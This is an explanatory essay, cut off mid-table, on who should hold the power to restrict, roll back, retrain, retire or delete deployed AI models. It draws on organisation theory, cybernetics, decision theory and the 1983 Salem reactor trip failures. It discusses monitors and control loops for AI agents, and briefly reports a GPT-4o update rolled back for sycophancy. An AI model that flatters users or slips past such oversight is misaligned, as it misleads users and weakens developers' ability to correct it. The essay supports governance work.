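# Who decides to retrain, roll back or retire an AI model

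## What can be undone when a deployed model is changed, and who decides

After releasing a model, AI developers continue to change how it works and who can use it. They limit usage, block some kinds of request, rewrite the model's standing instructions, restore an earlier version, train it further, or withdraw it. Some of these measures take minutes and have little lasting effect once the developer lifts them, while others take months or destroy something that nobody can rebuild. Somebody has to hold the *decision right* for each measure, which is the recognised power to make that decision and have others act on it. Dividing these rights within a developer, and between the developer and outsiders such as governments, is more a problem of organisation than of computer science. Reactor operators, software firms and medical device makers faced versions of this problem before AI companies did.

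### The parts of a deployed system

Users talk about "the model" as one thing, but it has parts that the developer can change separately. The central part is the *weights*, the numbers learned in training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, produces them. OpenAI takes a base model and trains it on example answers written by people or other models. The model then generates new answers, which OpenAI scores using a set of reward signals. After each round of scoring, OpenAI adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

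The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *Classifiers* are smaller models that detect and block certain requests or answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses them on Claude Fable 5 to catch risky biology requests, which then go to a model with less biological capability. Anthropic reports both classifier blocks and the model's own refusals to programmers as refusals, but adds a field naming the classifier when one is responsible. A developer can switch off a classifier in a moment, whereas a habit of refusing is stored in the model's weights.

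*Routing* software decides which model or server handles a request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes "GPT-5" as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, with smaller versions taking over once a user reaches a usage limit. Most systems also have *tools*, programs the model can call, such as a web search or a code editor. Finally, there is stored user data, which includes past conversations, remembered facts about the user and ratings of answers.

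A user who notices worse answers can't tell which part of the system is at fault, and the developer may not know either. In August and September 2025, three faults in routing and serving software degraded Claude's answers. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all the complaints to this infrastructure, so retraining the model would not have helped.

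### Eight interventions

| Intervention | What the developer does | Usual time to take effect | What reversal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limit | Caps how much each user may ask | Minutes | Lifting the cap |
| Filter | Sets a classifier to block or reroute some requests | Minutes to hours, if the classifier exists | Switching it off |
| System prompt change | Rewrites the standing instructions | Hours | Restoring the old text |
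| Rollback | Returns users to an earlier version | Hours to about a day | Redeploying the newer version |
| Retraining | Changes the weights by further training, or trains a replacement | Weeks to months | A rollback, if somebody kept the old weights |
| Withdrawal | Ends access, with or without a plan to restore it | Minutes to hours | Reopening access |
| Retirement | Ends availability lastingly, on a planned date | Weeks to months of notice | Stored weights and spare computing capacity |
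| Deletion of weights | Destroys every copy | Minutes, once staff have found all the copies | Nothing suffices: a new training run gives a different model |

These times are rough, and they cover only carrying out the change. The usage limit, the filter and the system prompt change are *reversible controls*, measures that a developer can easily lift. They still inconvenience users while they last, since a limit interrupts work and a filter tends to catch harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. But they are quick to apply. When OpenAI decided in April 2025 that an update to its GPT-4o model had gone wrong, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. The full rollback began on the Monday and took about 24 hours, because engineers had to keep the service stable while they moved all users to the earlier version.

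A change that is easy to undo can still stay in place for weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. On 26 March it changed how stored reasoning was handled, which introduced a bug that engineers fixed on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short, then removed it on 20 April after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. None of these changes altered the model's weights or was hard to undo. The delays came from noticing the problems and deciding what to do about them. The changes affected different users on different dates, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the complaints. The company later reset every subscriber's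 usage limits, but this did not make up for the hours people had spent with a worse assistant.

A model can be rolled back only if somebody kept the earlier version, including its system prompt and serving software as well as its weights. Even then, undoing a change may expose another fault. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround from the previous December, believing they had fixed the underlying fault. The workaround had been hiding a second fault, which now reached users. The engineers rolled the change back for two models where they saw signs of trouble, and then for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they never reproduced the fault there. That was probably the right decision for users. One drawback of acting before the facts were known is that nobody may ever establish whether Sonnet 4 had the fault. Once a faulty version stops running, engineers have only records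 to study, and Anthropic's privacy rules had already limited which conversations they could open.

Retraining is slower than rolling back. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, each with new training. That is about one every ten weeks, which gives a sense of scale but doesn't measure how long a training run takes. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a course chapter on AI systems that handle personal data, distinguishes incremental retraining, which updates the existing model with new data, from full retraining, which starts from scratch. Incremental retraining is quicker but risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which the new training overwrites what the model had learned before and makes it worse at older tasks. More training may not bring the old behaviour back, and the only reliable way to do so is to restore the old weights.

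A developer can withdraw a model as quickly as it can impose a usage limit, and can restore access just as quickly. But withdrawal can cause problems for the people and programs that depend on the model. The same course chapter advises developers to map every application that uses a model's output before shutting it down, and to run the old and new systems side by side for a while, since sudden removal can disrupt a business. Individuals may depend on a model too. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and restoring access later does not make up for going without that advice during a bad week.

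Models are usually retired to save money. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so a retired Claude model could in principle return. A retired model can also remain available to some users. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of the Claude website can still use it, and programmers can get access on request.

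Once a developer deletes a model's weights, it can no longer restore the model from them. Deletion is the clearest example of an *irreversible intervention*, meaning a change that a developer cannot fully undo, or can undo only at great cost. A developer may still delete weights to prevent their theft, or because they may hold personal data from training that European law may require it to erase. Deletion can be very quick. If the files are encrypted, destroying the key is enough, though staff must first make sure that no readable backup survives.

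Some of the fastest measures are hard or impossible to undo. Deletion can take as little time as setting a usage limit, but it is the only measure listed here that cannot be reversed. Retraining is among the slowest, yet a developer that kept the old weights can reverse it in about a day. Engineers can withdraw a model and restore it quickly, but the effects of withdrawal on a user are sometimes permanent. A company that left all fast decisions to junior staff and reserved slow ones for executives would therefore have withdrawal and deletion decided by people too junior to make those decisions.

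### Four steps in a decision

"Who decides?" is too coarse a question, because several people usually have a part in a decision. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split it into four steps:

- *initiation*: somebody draws up a proposal;
- *ratification*: somebody chooses which proposals go ahead;
- *implementation*: somebody carries out the approved proposal;
- *monitoring*: somebody measures how the people responsible performed, and rewards them accordingly.

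The economists Fama and Jensen wanted to explain why large companies survive although their managers own little of them. Managers who bear little of the gain or loss from a decision may choose what suits themselves. Fama and Jensen argued that lasting organisations limit this problem by having one set of people initiate and implement decisions ("decision management") and another ratify and monitor them ("decision control"). The same people initiate and implement a decision because both tasks need detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. Others ratify and monitor it so that nobody approves or grades their own work. Accountants follow the same rule when they advise that a clerk who sends out bills should not also record the payments.

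Fama and Jensen allowed an exception for small firms where a few people have all the relevant knowledge and also own the business. In these firms, separation costs more than it saves, since the owners pay for their own mistakes. A five-person AI company looks more like a small nonprofit, because the harm from a bad change to its model would fall largely on users, who do not own the company. Fama and Jensen expected separation even in small nonprofits, because the managers do not bear the financial effects of their decisions.

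The theory concerns private organisations and protects the people entitled to what is left after the bills are paid, who in most large companies are the shareholders. A board that ratifies a model's retirement is protecting their money. Users' losses count only to the extent that they hurt the company, and this gap is the main argument for giving someone outside the company a say.

### Formal and real authority

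An organisation can separate the four steps on paper and still have one team deciding everything. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the effective control over decisions. Real authority goes to whoever has the information. In the paper's model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one, and a superior may investigate too. If the superior learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she does best to approve the recommendation, because a project she picked herself might turn out worse.

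Let E be the probability that the superior learns the facts, and e the probability that the subordinate does. Let B be the value to the superior of her favourite project, and α the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Her expected payoff is then

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (the cost of her own investigation).

The middle term covers the cases that the subordinate decides in practice. They make up (1 − E)·e of the total.

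When a decision is urgent, the superior investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without investigating. Aghion and Tirole add that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it.

The model also assumes that even a project the superior would not have chosen is, on average, no worse for her than doing nothing. That is reasonable for many business proposals, but much less so for deleting weights or for replacing a model and discarding the old version, where one bad approval could outweigh the gains from many good ones. If the assumption fails, an uninformed superior should refuse, at least until she knows more.

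### An invented retraining request

Suppose a developer's chatbot has begun to give overconfident answers about which medicines are safe to take together. The team that trains the model's behaviour proposes further training on corrected conversations and wants the new version in service within ten days. A safety committee has to approve the proposal, the training team and the deployment engineers will carry it out, and a separate group will check the answers afterwards. This arrangement largely fits the separation Fama and Jensen describe, in which the people who propose and carry out a decision are not the ones who approve it and monitor the results.

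But the training team chose the tests, ran them and wrote the summary, which the committee gets the afternoon before launch. If the committee forms its own view of one proposal in five (E = 0.2) and the team understands the effects of nine in ten (e = 0.9), the team has real authority over (1 − 0.2) × 0.9, or 72%, of the proposals. If a tighter deadline reduces the committee's figure to one in twenty, the team's share rises to about 86%, even though the committee's formal powers stay the same.

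The easiest remedy is to make the decision less urgent. An engineer on duty could switch on a filter for questions about medicines on the first day, which would protect users while the committee takes three weeks to decide instead of one afternoon. The committee could use that time to run its own tests, including tests of abilities that the new training might have overwritten. It could also insist that the developer keep the old weights ready to serve.

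If the weights are kept, a subordinate can change the model without prior approval, and the superior can review the result and reverse it only if the loss exceeds the cost of reversal. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. It works well for filters and system prompts but is useless for deletion, which a later review cannot undo.

Closer checking also has disadvantages. In the model, subordinates put less effort into investigating when they expect a superior to overrule them, and they may withhold information if their aims differ enough from hers. Engineers might therefore report fewer faults to a committee that blocks most proposals.

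The filter in this example calls for a *right to restrict*, the power to limit or stop a system. Lifting it calls for a *right to restore*, the power to return the system to full service, and the engineer who holds one need not hold the other. Five questions bring out how an organisation divided these powers, whether the system was a reactor, a trading program, a medical device or a chatbot:

- Who could restrict or stop it?
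- Who could restore it?
- Who could make the change permanent?
- How long did each step take, including the time before anyone noticed the fault?
- What could nobody recover afterwards?

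## What cybernetics and decision theory say about fast and slow controls

Before a developer assigns decision rights, it has to know how many different measures it needs, how many levels of people should oversee them, and how long to wait before taking a step it can't undo. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations, addresses the first two questions, and decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, addresses the third. Most of this work is older than modern AI, so how useful it is to a developer depends on whether its assumptions still hold.

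### How many responses a controller needs

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out a lower limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R, played on a table with one row for each disturbance and one column for each response. D picks a row, R sees it and picks a column, and the cell where they meet holds the outcome. R tries to keep the outcomes within an acceptable set, whatever D does. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities in a set its *variety*.

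He then required that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so R has to change its response whenever D changes the disturbance. Under that condition, a table with r rows and c columns leaves at least r/c different outcomes. Ashby named this the *law of requisite variety*.

Suppose that 16 different faults can appear in a chatbot, and that the engineers on duty have four responses: a filter, a usage limit, a changed system prompt and a rollback. Even if they always choose well, at least 16/4 = 4 different outcomes remain. If only one outcome counts as fully corrected, the engineers can reach it for at most four of the 16 faults. Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into subtraction. In bits (logarithms to base 2), 16 faults have a variety of 4 and four responses have a variety of 2, so

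V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) = 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

Eight responses would lower the limit to 1 bit, and it would take 16 to reach zero.

The result depends heavily on the condition about columns. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Two of them drink sherry and the other drinks gin, so two bottles are enough for three guests. Ashby covered such cases with a looser version of the law, which also subtracts the variety that disappears without any change of response. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of systems theory, attributes this reduction to buffering. The entry also rejects a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium, for example, can only raise or lower the rate of its random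 movements, yet it usually finds food and avoids poison.

Withdrawing a model has the same result whatever the fault, because the model stops giving any answers, good or bad. A developer that only wanted to prevent further harm from its model would therefore need no other response, but one that also wants to keep the service running needs many. Staff on duty who have only an off switch may hesitate to use it, which is a reason to give them several kinds of filter and limit as well.

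*A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2025) describes Ashby's condition, having enough different responses, as necessary but not sufficient for control, and proposes a version that accounts for scale. A support team of a thousand people can handle a thousand complaints in different ways, but none of those responses will correct a fault in the model weights that every user shares.

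### Ashby's two loops

A regulator with a fixed set of responses may sooner or later meet a disturbance that it can't handle. Ashby's solution was an *ultrastable* system, which has two feedback loops. The fast loop corrects errors continuously, using its current settings. The slow loop depends on a few *essential variables*, quantities such as body temperature that must stay within limits if the system is to survive. The loops work together as follows:

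1. Disturbances arrive, and the fast loop counters them.
2. While the essential variables stay within their limits, the slow loop does nothing.
3. When one of them leaves its limits, the slow loop changes the fast loop's settings in a sudden step.
4. The fast loop runs with the new settings. If the variable returns to its limits, the settings stay. Otherwise the slow loop makes another change.

Di Paolo (2006) connects this design with Ashby's claim that many organisms face frequent small shocks to their main variables and occasional sudden changes to their parameters. Ashby built a machine that worked this way, the homeostat, which *The ECCO System* describes as having a fixed overall structure and a variable internal one. A developer could copy this structure by deciding in advance who may order retraining and what triggers it, while leaving the content of the retraining open.

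For a chatbot, the fast loop might be the filters and limits that engineers adjust daily, and the slow loop might be retraining. One essential variable might be the rate of dangerous answers about medicines. As long as the filters keep that rate low enough, the developer doesn't retrain the model and so doesn't risk damaging its other abilities. This works only if the developer measures the right things. Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems that users reported with Claude Code in spring 2026, so a slow loop that relied on those tests would have done nothing.

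The homeostat reached workable settings by trial and error, and a bad setting only delayed it. A badly retrained chatbot can harm people before anyone notices, so the developer has to run most of its trials before release.

### Why the slow loop has to be slow

When one control loop changes the settings of another, the outer loop should normally wait until the inner one has settled. Engineers call this *separation of time scales*. A common rule in industrial control is to make the inner loop at least three to five times as fast as the outer one. Otherwise the outer loop reacts to errors the inner loop is already removing.

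Suppose a chatbot gives 80 dangerous answers a day. Engineers tune a filter, and the number halves each day, to 40, 20, 10 and then 5. If the training team assumes after the first day that the number will stay at 40, it will make the model cautious enough to deal with 40 dangerous answers a day. By the time the new version is ready, the filter will have stopped most of them, and the model will also refuse harmless questions. The team may then retrain it to be less cautious, and the service may swing between too much caution and too little. If the team had waited four days before deciding, it would have seen the number fall to five.

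Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, derive a condition for physical systems in which an AI agent adjusts a controller's parameters and also switches between controllers. Each controller is stable on its own. The whole system will still settle if the average time between switches, τ, satisfies

τ > ln ν / (γ − Lρ).

Here γ is the rate at which a disturbance dies away while the parameters stay fixed, and Lρ is the part of that rate lost because the parameters keep changing. The factor ν is the most by which a switch can multiply the measured disturbance. Suppose a switch can double the disturbance and γ is 0.1 a day. With fixed parameters, switches should be at least seven days apart on average. If adjustments halve the decay rate, the minimum rises to about 14 days. Delays in sensing or deciding reduce the margin in a similar way. In a simulation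 with two controllers, the formula gave a minimum interval of 1.30 seconds, and the system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds.

Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the formula's constants may be hard to establish for systems that include large language models, so no developer could use it to set a retraining schedule. The general lesson is that a developer that keeps adjusting its filters should change the model itself less often. The condition applies to the average time between switches and allows a few extra ones, so it permits a single emergency stop but not repeated stops and restarts.

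The fast loop also has a deadline. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, analyzes monitors that check an AI agent at intervals. In its model, detecting a violation and reacting to it must together take less time than the agent takes to leave its safe range. A committee that meets weekly therefore can't serve as the fast loop for a fault that does its damage within an hour.

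### Aulin's law of requisite hierarchy

The Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin considered what happens when regulators are weak or unsure what to do. As Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* points out, a controller must know which response suits which disturbance as well as having enough responses. With that uncertainty included, Ashby's law becomes

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

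H is variety in bits, weighted by how often each possibility occurs. E stands for the outcomes, D the disturbances, R the responses and K buffering. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. Ashby had derived much the same inequality in 1956.

If the engineers in the example always know which of their four responses to use, H(R|D) is zero and the limit is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. If they can only narrow the choice to two responses for each fault and then have to guess, H(R|D) is 1 and the limit rises to 3 bits. They have the same four responses, but at least eight outcomes remain instead of four.

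Aulin's *law of requisite hierarchy*, as Joslyn (1993), in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy*, gives it, is that weaker and more uncertain regulators need more levels of regulation to reach the same result. A simple case with equal levels shows why. Suppose each level works on whatever variety the level below has left, and can remove at most

r = H(R) − H(R|D) + K

bits. Then n levels leave at least H(D) − n·r bits. To bring the outcomes down to an acceptable variety H*, an organisation needs

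n ≥ (H(D) − H*) / r.

With 4 bits of disturbance, no buffering and an H* of zero, well-informed engineers (r = 2) need at least two levels, while engineers who have to guess between two responses (r = 1) need at least four.

An extra level of control therefore helps a firm only if that level has useful knowledge and responses of its own. A committee that approves every proposal has only one response, so its H(R) is zero and, without buffering, it does not reduce the variety of outcomes. A committee that runs its own tests and can order a different remedy may reduce that variety considerably. Better training for the engineers on duty may also substitute for an extra level.

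Adding managers won't necessarily improve control. The inequality gives only a minimum number of levels, and an organisation can have that many and still fail. Each level also adds noise and delay to the information passing through it, so Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* recommends making each level as capable as possible and keeping the number of levels small. Aulin claimed only that hierarchy could compensate for weak regulators "to a certain extent". A level of regulation needn't be a rank in a company, since software or an outside laboratory could provide one.

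The law also assumes that every level pursues the same goal. Fama and Jensen wanted someone other than the proposer to approve decisions because managers might act in their own interest, and the inequality doesn't account for that. Aulin also wasn't writing about firms. The abstract of his original article, *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979), describes a theory of social hierarchies and social classes. According to *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy; The Sociocybernetics of Arvid Aulin*, he concluded that societies need less hierarchy as production per person rises. The law is a reason to ask what each level of approval adds, but it can't determine how many levels an AI developer should have.

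### Beer's viable system model

In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), the British management theorist Stafford Beer applied cybernetics to whole organisations. His *viable system model* sets out the functions an organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Function | Beer's label | Task | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | System 1 | Does the main work | Teams running a chatbot and a programming assistant |
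| Coordination | System 2 | Keeps operating teams from disrupting one another | A shared calendar of model changes |
| Control | System 3 | Sets rules and allocates resources for current work | A head of deployment |
| Audit | System 3* | Checks operations directly | Staff who test the live models |
| Planning | System 4 | Studies the outside world and the future | Staff who assess new risks and plan new models |
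| Policy | System 5 | Balances present and future needs | The chief executive and the board |

The pattern repeats at every scale. The chatbot team is itself a viable system, with its own operations, control and policy, so it can handle many problems without involving the rest of the company.

Beer also included an alarm channel, which he called *algedonic*, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. When a team's performance departs from what it should be able to achieve, managers receive an alarm. If nobody corrects the problem within a set time, the alarm moves up, and it can reach the top without middle managers summarising it or deciding whether to pass it on. Senior people then depend less on their subordinates' reports. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the channel gives a superior more real authority because she is more likely to learn the facts. Too many alarms would reduce that authority,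 because she could not investigate them all.

An alarm alerts people to a fault but doesn't authorize anyone to act on it. A developer still has to decide whether the engineer who first sees the fault may stop the model or must wait for an executive. Either choice has dangers, and the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies need central control and local discretion at the same time.

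One way to apply Beer's model is to assign decisions by what they affect. The chatbot team could set a filter for its own product, and the head of deployment could order a rollback that affects several products. The board would decide on retirement, because that requires weighing present costs against future needs. It would also decide on deletion, even though deletion is quick to carry out.

Critics object that Beer's model is hard to test. An analyst can find the listed functions in almost any organisation that has survived, and after a failure can nearly always identify one that was missing or weak. Defenders reply that the model is a diagnostic tool and should be judged by whether it helps managers notice gaps. That is a fair defence of using it as a checklist, but it isn't evidence that firms organised on Beer's lines do better than others. The best-known trial, in Chile in the early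 1970s, was inconclusive because a coup overthrew President Salvador Allende's government and ended the work. Beer added five chapters about the trial to his second edition, but he was not an independent judge of his own design. Researchers could test the model by comparing how long firms with and without a separate audit channel take to notice the same kinds of fault.

### Fast and slow actions in the Social Responsibility Stack

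In December 2025, an engineer at the University of Waterloo applied control theory directly to the oversight of AI systems. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes six layers. They turn values into measurable limits, model the system's effects on society, build in safeguards, collect signals from users, audit the system in service and govern the whole. He writes the intervention in force at time t as a pair:

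u(t) = (u_F(t), u_S(k)).

The fast part, u_F, includes blocking or withholding uncertain answers, limiting usage and adding friction to the interface. The slow part, u_S, changes only with each governance cycle, k, and includes policy changes, rollback authorisations and retraining orders. A governance board sets the thresholds for the fast actions in advance and decides the slow ones itself. The design resembles Ashby's two loops.

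Basir is inconsistent about rollback. His equation puts authorising a rollback among the slow actions, but elsewhere he lists rollback among the actions the system triggers automatically when a measurement crosses its threshold. A board could reconcile the two by approving a rollback in advance, to a named version and under stated conditions. That would suit rollback, which is fairly quick and reversible.

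He also proposes choosing the smallest intervention that brings the system back within its limits. He measures size by disruption to operations, such as lost output, extra work for staff and delays to the service. This measure does not separately account for whether an intervention can be undone, so deleting a little-used model could count as small. A developer that adopted the rule would need to count irreversible steps as larger.

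The paper is a preprint, and its case studies are illustrations rather than reports of systems in use. Basir does not claim that his design is stable or optimal.

### The value of waiting

Control theory explains why the slow loop should wait for the fast one. Economists have a separate reason to delay when a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which concerned whether to build on natural land. Building can't be undone, but people who wait can still build later, once they know more about the land's value. This flexibility is worth something even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages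 will choose irreversible options too often.

An invented example applies this argument to an AI model. Retiring the model causes a loss of 100, in any unit. A suspected fault has a 0.3 probability of being real and, if real, does harm of 10 a day. A ten-day investigation will settle the question, and the developer will retire the model only if the fault is real. In the meantime, the developer can restrict the model, which causes a loss of 2 a day and removes 90% of the harm.

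If the developer had to choose at once between retiring the model and keeping it for good, it would probably retire it. The expected harm is 3 a day, which passes 100 after little more than a month. Waiting gives it better options:

- Retire now: 100
- Investigate without a restriction: 0.3 × (10 × 10 + 100) = 60
- Restrict and investigate: 10 × 2 + 0.3 × (10 × 1 + 100) = 53

The option to wait and learn is therefore worth 40 to the developer, or 47 with the restriction. Most of the saving comes from the 70% chance that the model turns out to be sound and stays in service.

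The restriction matters more when the suspected harm is greater. It raises the level of harm above which retiring the model at once is the best option from about 23 a day to about 167 a day. A developer that has built a good filter in advance can therefore investigate faults about seven times as serious before it takes an irreversible step. But if the harm is below about 7 a day, the developer does better to investigate without the restriction.

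These figures count everyone's costs, but the developer may bear only some of them. If it bears the full cost of the restriction and the retirement but only a tenth of the harm, investigating without a restriction costs it 33, compared with about 50 with one. It will therefore leave the model unrestricted, even though restricting it is better overall. This strengthens the case for letting somebody outside the company impose a restriction.

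Waiting also doesn't help if nobody learns anything from it. If the investigation failed and the developer retired the model after ten days of restriction, the expected total would be 20 + 3 + 100 = 123. An investigation therefore needs a deadline and enough staff to meet it.

### When the harm itself cannot be undone

So far, the retirement has been the only irreversible event in the example. Now suppose that the fault, if real, also brings a 1% chance each day of a disaster costing 10,000, and that the restriction reduces this chance to 0.1%. Suppose also that the developer can remove all the harm by temporarily withdrawing the model, at a cost of 5 a day.

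| Option | Expected cost without the disaster risk | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Retire now | 100 | 100 |
| Investigate without a restriction | 60 | 347 |
| Restrict and investigate | 53 | 83 |
| Withdraw and investigate | 80 | 80 |

Leaving the model unrestricted is now by far the worst choice, and temporary withdrawal is slightly better than the restriction. Withdrawal is still better than immediate retirement, because it prevents the disaster and lets the developer bring the model back if the alarm was false. Immediate retirement would be better only if the losses from withdrawal exceeded 7 a day. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a strong reason to stop a model quickly, but a much weaker reason to make a permanent decision about it.

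All this assumes that the restriction works against the disaster. If it reduced only the everyday harm, restricting and investigating would cost about 340. Nagaraj and Lee examine events so sudden that no monitor can react in time, such as a payment that an agent has already sent. If such an event occurs at a rate Λ that monitoring can't affect, its probability over a period T is

1 − e^(−ΛT).

A risk of 0.1% a day adds up to about 31% over a year, however good the monitoring. The paper makes clear that this conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. The practical question is whether a control prevents the harmful action or responds to it afterwards. A filter that blocks a dangerous request before the model answers can lower the daily risk, while a program that searches yesterday's conversations for suspicious patterns can't prevent harm that has already happened. Trading firms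 likewise put hard limits on orders before a trade because they may be unable to reverse it later.

### Why stopping can need less evidence than restarting

In the original example, without the disaster, the restriction causes a loss of 2 a day and prevents harm of 9 a day if the fault is real, so it is worth imposing when the probability of a fault exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. The same threshold applies to lifting it, so an engineer needs to be only about 22% sure that there is a fault to restrict the model, but whoever restores it should be at least 78% sure that there is none. With the disaster included, the restriction prevents expected harm of 99 a day if the fault is real. The threshold then falls to about 2%, and whoever restores the model should be about 98% sure that it is safe.

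The asymmetry can also be reversed. If hospitals relied on the model and the restriction caused a loss of 8 a day, the original threshold would rise to about 89%. Stopping the model would then require strong evidence of a fault, and modest doubt about the fault would justify restoring service.

People also have less time to decide whether to impose the restriction than whether to lift it. At the original 30% probability of a fault, and with the disaster risk included, the expected loss is 33 for each day without the restriction and about 5 for each day with it. The person who imposes it may have to act on one alarming report, while the person who lifts it can usually wait for test results.

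A single threshold can also make a restriction switch on and off repeatedly when the estimate hovers around it. Engineers avoid this with *hysteresis*, which means using separate thresholds for imposing the restriction and lifting it. A developer might restrict a model when the probability of a fault rises above 22% and restore it only when the probability falls below 10%. Eslami and Yu prove that a gap of this kind guarantees a minimum time between switches in the systems they study. Their aim is stability, and the result doesn't by itself favour caution, because a developer could equally create the gap by raising the threshold for restricting the model.

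Restrictions can also make evidence harder to find. If a filter stops every dangerous answer, the conversation records will look safe whether or not the underlying fault remains. Nagaraj and Lee avoid a similar problem by having their monitors track the actions an agent attempts, not just the level of risk after controls have taken effect. A developer could likewise record what the model would have answered, as long as it kept those answers from users.

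These arguments support giving many people the right to restrict a model and fewer people the right to restore it, as some writers now propose for AI. However, staff have little reason to lift a restriction, since nobody will blame them for keeping it. If a mistaken restriction does 2 units of harm a day, after 50 days it has done as much harm as retiring the model, so whoever can restore the model also needs a deadline for deciding.

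## Nuclear reactors: one operator can stop, many must agree to restart

American nuclear plants have long let an operator at the controls shut a reactor down in seconds without asking anyone, but required a review, a manager's approval and sometimes the government's consent to restart it. This is partly because stopping a reactor needs less evidence than restarting it. In February 1983, staff at the Salem plant in New Jersey stopped a reactor promptly and restarted it the next day without noticing that its automatic shutdown system had failed.

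### How a reactor trip works

A *trip*, also called a scram, is a rapid shutdown of a reactor. Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. In a plant like Salem, electric power holds the rods above the core. The current passes through two circuit breakers, and if either opens, gravity drops the rods into the core.

An automatic protection system measures quantities such as the water level in the steam generators and signals the breakers to open when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Operators can send the same signal with a switch. They don't have to know what has gone wrong, because the response is the same for many faults.

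The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a running reactor to have a licensed senior operator in the control room and another licensed person at the controls at all times. After a trip, operators still have to keep the fuel cooled with pumps, because radioactive decay continues to heat it, at first with about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full power.

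### Salem, February 1983

Each breaker at Salem Unit 1 had two devices that could open it. The automatic signal triggered only one, the undervoltage attachment, while the manual switch triggered both. If the undervoltage attachments on both breakers failed, the automatic trip would fail too, but the manual trip would still work.

The NRC (1983) described what happened in a letter to Senator Joseph Biden. On 22 February, an electrical failure disabled a coolant pump, the normal lighting and the controls of the pump supplying water to the steam generators. The control room supervisor ordered a manual trip at about the moment the protection system signalled an automatic one. The breakers did not respond to the automatic signal, but the manual command came 3.6 seconds later and the rods fell. With so many other alarms to deal with, nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed.

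Staff at the plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, reviewed the event before restarting. They had a computer printout of each signal and its time, but used it only to check the order of events, which looked right. The intervals between signals would have revealed the failure, but the plant's procedures did not explicitly require anyone to check them. The assistant general manager approved the restart on the afternoon of 23 February, convinced that his staff had understood and corrected the previous day's problems.

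On 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, the water level in one steam generator fell too low and the automatic trip failed again. The operators tripped the reactor by hand within 30 seconds. NRC inspectors arrived the next day, and their questions led the company to reread the earlier printout and discover the first failure, four days after it happened.

The assistant general manager had formal authority over the restart, but he depended on reviewers who had concentrated on the pumps and the power supply. A second signature on the same summary would have added little. Somebody had to ask whether the breakers had opened when they should have, because the reactor could have stopped even if they had not.

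At the time, NRC staff estimated the chance of a failed trip at about 3 in 100,000 for each demand. The two failures in four days were not independent, because nobody had repaired the breakers in between. If they had been independent, two failures so close together would have been almost impossible at that rate. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) attributes the failures to a combination of probable causes, including wear, dirt and poor lubrication. The company had no maintenance procedure for these breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation. It had classed repair work in January 1983 as unrelated to safety, so its quality assurance staff did not review the work.

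Some evidence about the cause of the failures was permanently lost. Shortly after the second failure, staff lubricated all but one of the failed attachments, after which they worked every time. The remaining one was damaged before outside specialists could inspect it. The repair made the breakers safer but the cause harder to establish. Anthropic's precautionary rollback of Sonnet 4 in 2025 had a similar effect.

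### How much time the operators had

According to the NRC, neither event seriously endangered the public, because the reactor was at low power and the operators acted quickly. The agency also estimated what would happen if a plant of this type lost all its main feedwater at full power and the automatic trip failed.

| What the operators do | Estimated result |
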